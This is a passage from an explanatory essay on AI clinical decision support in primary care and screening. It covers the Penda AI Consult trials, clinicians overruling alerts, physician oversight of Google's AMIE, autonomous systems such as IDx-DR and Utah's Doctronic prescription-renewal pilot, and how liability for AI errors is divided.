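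*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the newer version, AI Consult, in almost 40,000 visits, with half of the clinicians at each clinic assigned to use it. Independent physicians rated a sample of the notes without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29 percent of visits with the tool and 35 percent without it, and treatment errors in about 49 percent with it and 57 percent without it.

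Those rates depend on strict and somewhat inconsistent grading. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Clinicians with the tool also wrote longer notes, which may have made their care look better to someone who saw only the notes. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The alerts made little difference in the first month. Between 35 and 40 percent of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, and the rate was similar among clinicians who could not see the alerts because the tool ran silently. Penda then appointed champions at each clinic, coached individual clinicians, and told them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20 percent among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40 percent among those who could not.

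This campaign changed the AI's role without changing the rule about who decides. Clinicians could still overrule a red alert, but each overruled alert counted against them in a ranking. The ranking did not distinguish clinicians who hadn't read an alert from those who had a good reason to reject it. One clinician complained that the AI gave red alerts for prescribing injections even after the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

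Clinicians probably often had good reason to reject an alert. The physician raters found a diagnostic error in only 46 percent of the visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis. Pushing the number of unresolved alerts towards zero would therefore make clinicians give way in many cases where the raters saw nothing wrong. Green ticks could also mislead. By the raters' standard, there were diagnostic errors in about 20 percent of the visits that ended with a green tick for diagnosis, and treatment errors in a third of those that ended with one for treatment.

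### What happened when researchers followed the patients

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a later randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. They added no incentives to follow the AI. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included deaths and unresolved symptoms. It occurred in 2.2 percent of patients whose clinician had the AI and 2.0 percent of the others.

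Michigan Public reports the result as a 23 percent decrease that was not statistically significant. That figure is adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians. The unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the AI. Chance could explain either result. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told the broadcaster that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The notes improved again, and reviewers more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate.

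The trial gives the most detailed account of disagreement in live care. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92 percent mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284 cases.

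The panel judged at least 521 of the 805 decisions to depart from the advice unjustified, even assuming that as many of the unjustified responses as possible were cases of full compliance. Clinicians at Penda therefore seem to have overruled the AI too often, whereas several laboratory experiments raised more concern about clinicians deferring too much. However, a clinician who had a good reason but didn't write it down may have looked careless to the panel. Few patients in either group fared badly, so many of the responses the panel criticised cannot have done much harm within two weeks.

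### Warnings in the record

Systems in live use keep a record of disagreements between staff and the AI that never become complaints. The Aberdeen staff logged how long they spent on each case that only the AI had flagged and why they dismissed the flag. Such a log shows how often disagreements arise in ordinary work and, with follow-up, could show how often staff were right to overrule the AI.

These studies don't measure blame. Korom and colleagues describe two deaths among the patient safety reports at Penda. One was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician was in the group with AI Consult. The tool issued several red alerts that recommended reassessing the child's breathing and giving oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because this was early in the rollout, when the alerts did not display reliably and Penda was not yet tracking whether clinicians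 acknowledged them.

The other patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The tool was running silently and had logged several red alerts about the heart and lungs, but the clinician did not have access to it. Nobody could fairly blame the clinician for ignoring the alerts, though the family might still ask why the clinic had a system that produced warnings and did not show them to the clinician.

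Penda's reviewers judged that both deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had used the tool correctly. This finding about causes doesn't settle whether a clinician was careless, or whether Penda should be held responsible for a display that failed to show the alerts.

Screening produces similar evidence against its staff. If the London arbitrations had been real, the records of 80 women who later had cancer would show that an AI had flagged them and two people had overruled it. Participants in the radiology experiments judged radiologists most harshly in that situation. The Aberdeen workflow offers some protection, because its readers give their opinion before they see the AI's result, and mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had done so. But a patient's lawyer could point out that reviewers dismissed most flags within half a minute.

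### An AI that drafts for a physician to approve

Google's AMIE, a conversational system that interviews patients, is closer to a human trainee. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested a version called g-AMIE that takes the patient's history and drafts a diagnosis and a management plan, but is not allowed to give the patient medical advice. A primary care physician later reviews the draft on a screen designed for the purpose, and remains accountable for the diagnosis, the plan and the patient's care. The supervising physicians in the study had at least five years of experience.

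Because g-AMIE is barred from giving patients advice, a physician can reject its draft without withdrawing a plan the patient has already agreed to. Under one model in Shared CAIRE, a physician might have to withdraw such a plan, since the AI could agree on it with the patient before a clinician saw it. g-AMIE's arrangement is also the simplest for handling disagreement, because the draft has no standing until the physician accepts it.

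The researchers compared g-AMIE with primary care physicians and with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, in randomised virtual consultations of the kind used to examine medical students. Neither g-AMIE nor the clinicians were allowed to give advice. Independent physicians rated g-AMIE higher than both groups for its history-taking, its diagnoses and plans, and its avoidance of advice. But the ban on advice was designed for an AI, so the result doesn't mean that g-AMIE would do better than a physician in an ordinary consultation.

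By March 2026, AMIE was talking to real patients in a primary care clinic before their visits. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports interviews with five of the seven people who supervised the conversations for safety. They thought AMIE was thorough and generally agreed with its interpretation of the cases. They said older patients often took a long time, partly because they typed slowly. They considered AMIE a "resident-level tool" that works best under clear supervision.

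They warned that clinicians might rely on it too much or become anchored to its diagnosis. The arrangement itself creates this risk, because a physician who reads a complete history and a finished plan has not formed an independent view and can't easily do so without repeating the interview. The AI also chose which questions to ask. If it never asked about blood thinners, a headache after a fall may look harmless in the draft, and nothing there will prompt the physician to disagree. A consultant has the same problem with a trainee's notes, but usually knows the trainee's weaknesses and can go and see the patient.

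### When no clinician makes the decision

Some systems make a decision without a clinician. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first such system for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. It analyses photographs of the eye and reports whether the patient should see a specialist, and no clinician has to interpret the images. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, has said that it accepts responsibility for the system's diagnostic errors and carries malpractice insurance.

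Clinicians can disagree with such a system only after it has given its result, and they can catch a false alarm more easily than a missed case. A specialist who examines a referred patient will notice a false alarm, but a patient wrongly cleared may not see anyone until the next screening.

In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI renew prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes the pilot, in which a system from the company Doctronic can renew 192 drugs for chronic conditions. According to Fortune (2026), the pilot excludes pain medication, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and, for safety reasons, injectables. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication. The AI then renews prescriptions on its own, and the company samples 10 percent of its decisions. IT Brief UK adds that the system passes a case to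 a physician if it detects uncertainty.

These safeguards catch some kinds of error better than others. If doctors found no mistakes in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent. Random sampling will miss nine in ten later errors and find the rest only after the AI has issued the renewal. A physician sees a case beforehand only if the AI flags it as uncertain, so errors made with high confidence are not caught before the renewal is issued.

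Doctronic says its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2 percent of the time. How impressive that is depends on how often clinicians refuse renewals. If they approve 99 percent of requests, software that approved everything would match them 99 percent of the time while approving every dangerous renewal.

In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether an AI that renews prescriptions should be required to have access to the patient's existing record from an in-person provider. It weighed the benefits of this requirement against the information that American clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription, which is often incomplete too. Without the record, an AI could renew a drug that the patient's own doctor had good reason to stop, and neither the AI nor the doctor would detect the disagreement.

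Doctronic has taken on more of the risk than most makers of decision support. It bought a malpractice policy that covers the AI, and its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK that "we will take the risk". Legally, the doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for problems it causes. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello says courts have not yet decided whether the company would have the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has asked them to. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* suggests that the insurance arrangement may influence how courts and regulators eventually decide the question.

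Because insurance covers liability, a patient harmed by a bad renewal may have a better chance of compensation than one harmed by an ordinary decision-support tool. But a professional regulator may be less likely to call anyone to explain, because Utah agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract with the state. The contract provides some oversight instead, since the state can withdraw this protection if the company breaks the terms.

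The clinicians in charge of medical licensing in Utah, who usually do that regulating, were unhappy with the arrangement. Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reports that they said the pilot had blindsided them, although the initial results were encouraging.

### Dividing the cases

Pranav Rajpurkar, a researcher in medical AI, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argue in a *Radiology* editorial that radiologists and AI should divide their work instead of reviewing the same cases together by default. The AI might prepare a case before the radiologist interprets it, or it might draft the report afterward. *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, in Radiology Business, describes their case allocation model, in which the AI handles some scans alone, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

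They want to avoid two problems that arise when a person combines their judgment with an AI's: giving the AI too much weight (automation bias) and giving it too little (automation neglect). Evidence from live systems supports the concern about neglect. Penda's clinicians often didn't follow red alerts that experts thought were sound, and the London panels discarded most of the AI's advantage in finding later cancers.

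The same panels also removed thousands of false recalls, so the AI would not necessarily do better alone. Leaving a case to the AI removes the chance that a person would catch what it missed.

Case allocation also depends on sorting the scans correctly. If an AI does the sorting and misses a faint cancer, the scan will probably be among those that no radiologist reads. MASAI used risk scores to decide how many radiologists would read each scan. De Vries and colleagues simulated several ways of letting the AI replace the second reader when it agreed with the first, one of which cut the workload by 37 percent without missing any cancer that routine screening had found. Both studies kept at least one person reading every mammogram, so their results support using fewer readers but can't show that it is safe to use none.

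*Beyond autonomy* takes the opposing view, arguing for AI teammates instead of AI doctors. It cites a study in which skilled clinicians gave up correct judgments because an AI disagreed with them. This is odd support for teamwork, since clinicians who never see the AI's answer can't give up a correct judgment because of it. The finding does count against workflows that give clinicians the AI's answer without a procedure for handling disagreement.

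Rajpurkar and Topol did not think the technology was ready when they made their proposal. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Rajpurkar said "We're not there yet" and expected the change once an AI can manage the range of tasks a senior resident handles. He also suggested having independent bodies certify such systems.

Certification would help a hospital choose which scans to give the AI, but someone would still have to answer for the ones it misread. A radiologist who never saw a scan could hardly be blamed for missing the cancer in it, so the radiologist would no longer be a liability sink, at least for these scans. The patient would be better off only if the hospital or the manufacturer accepted responsibility instead.
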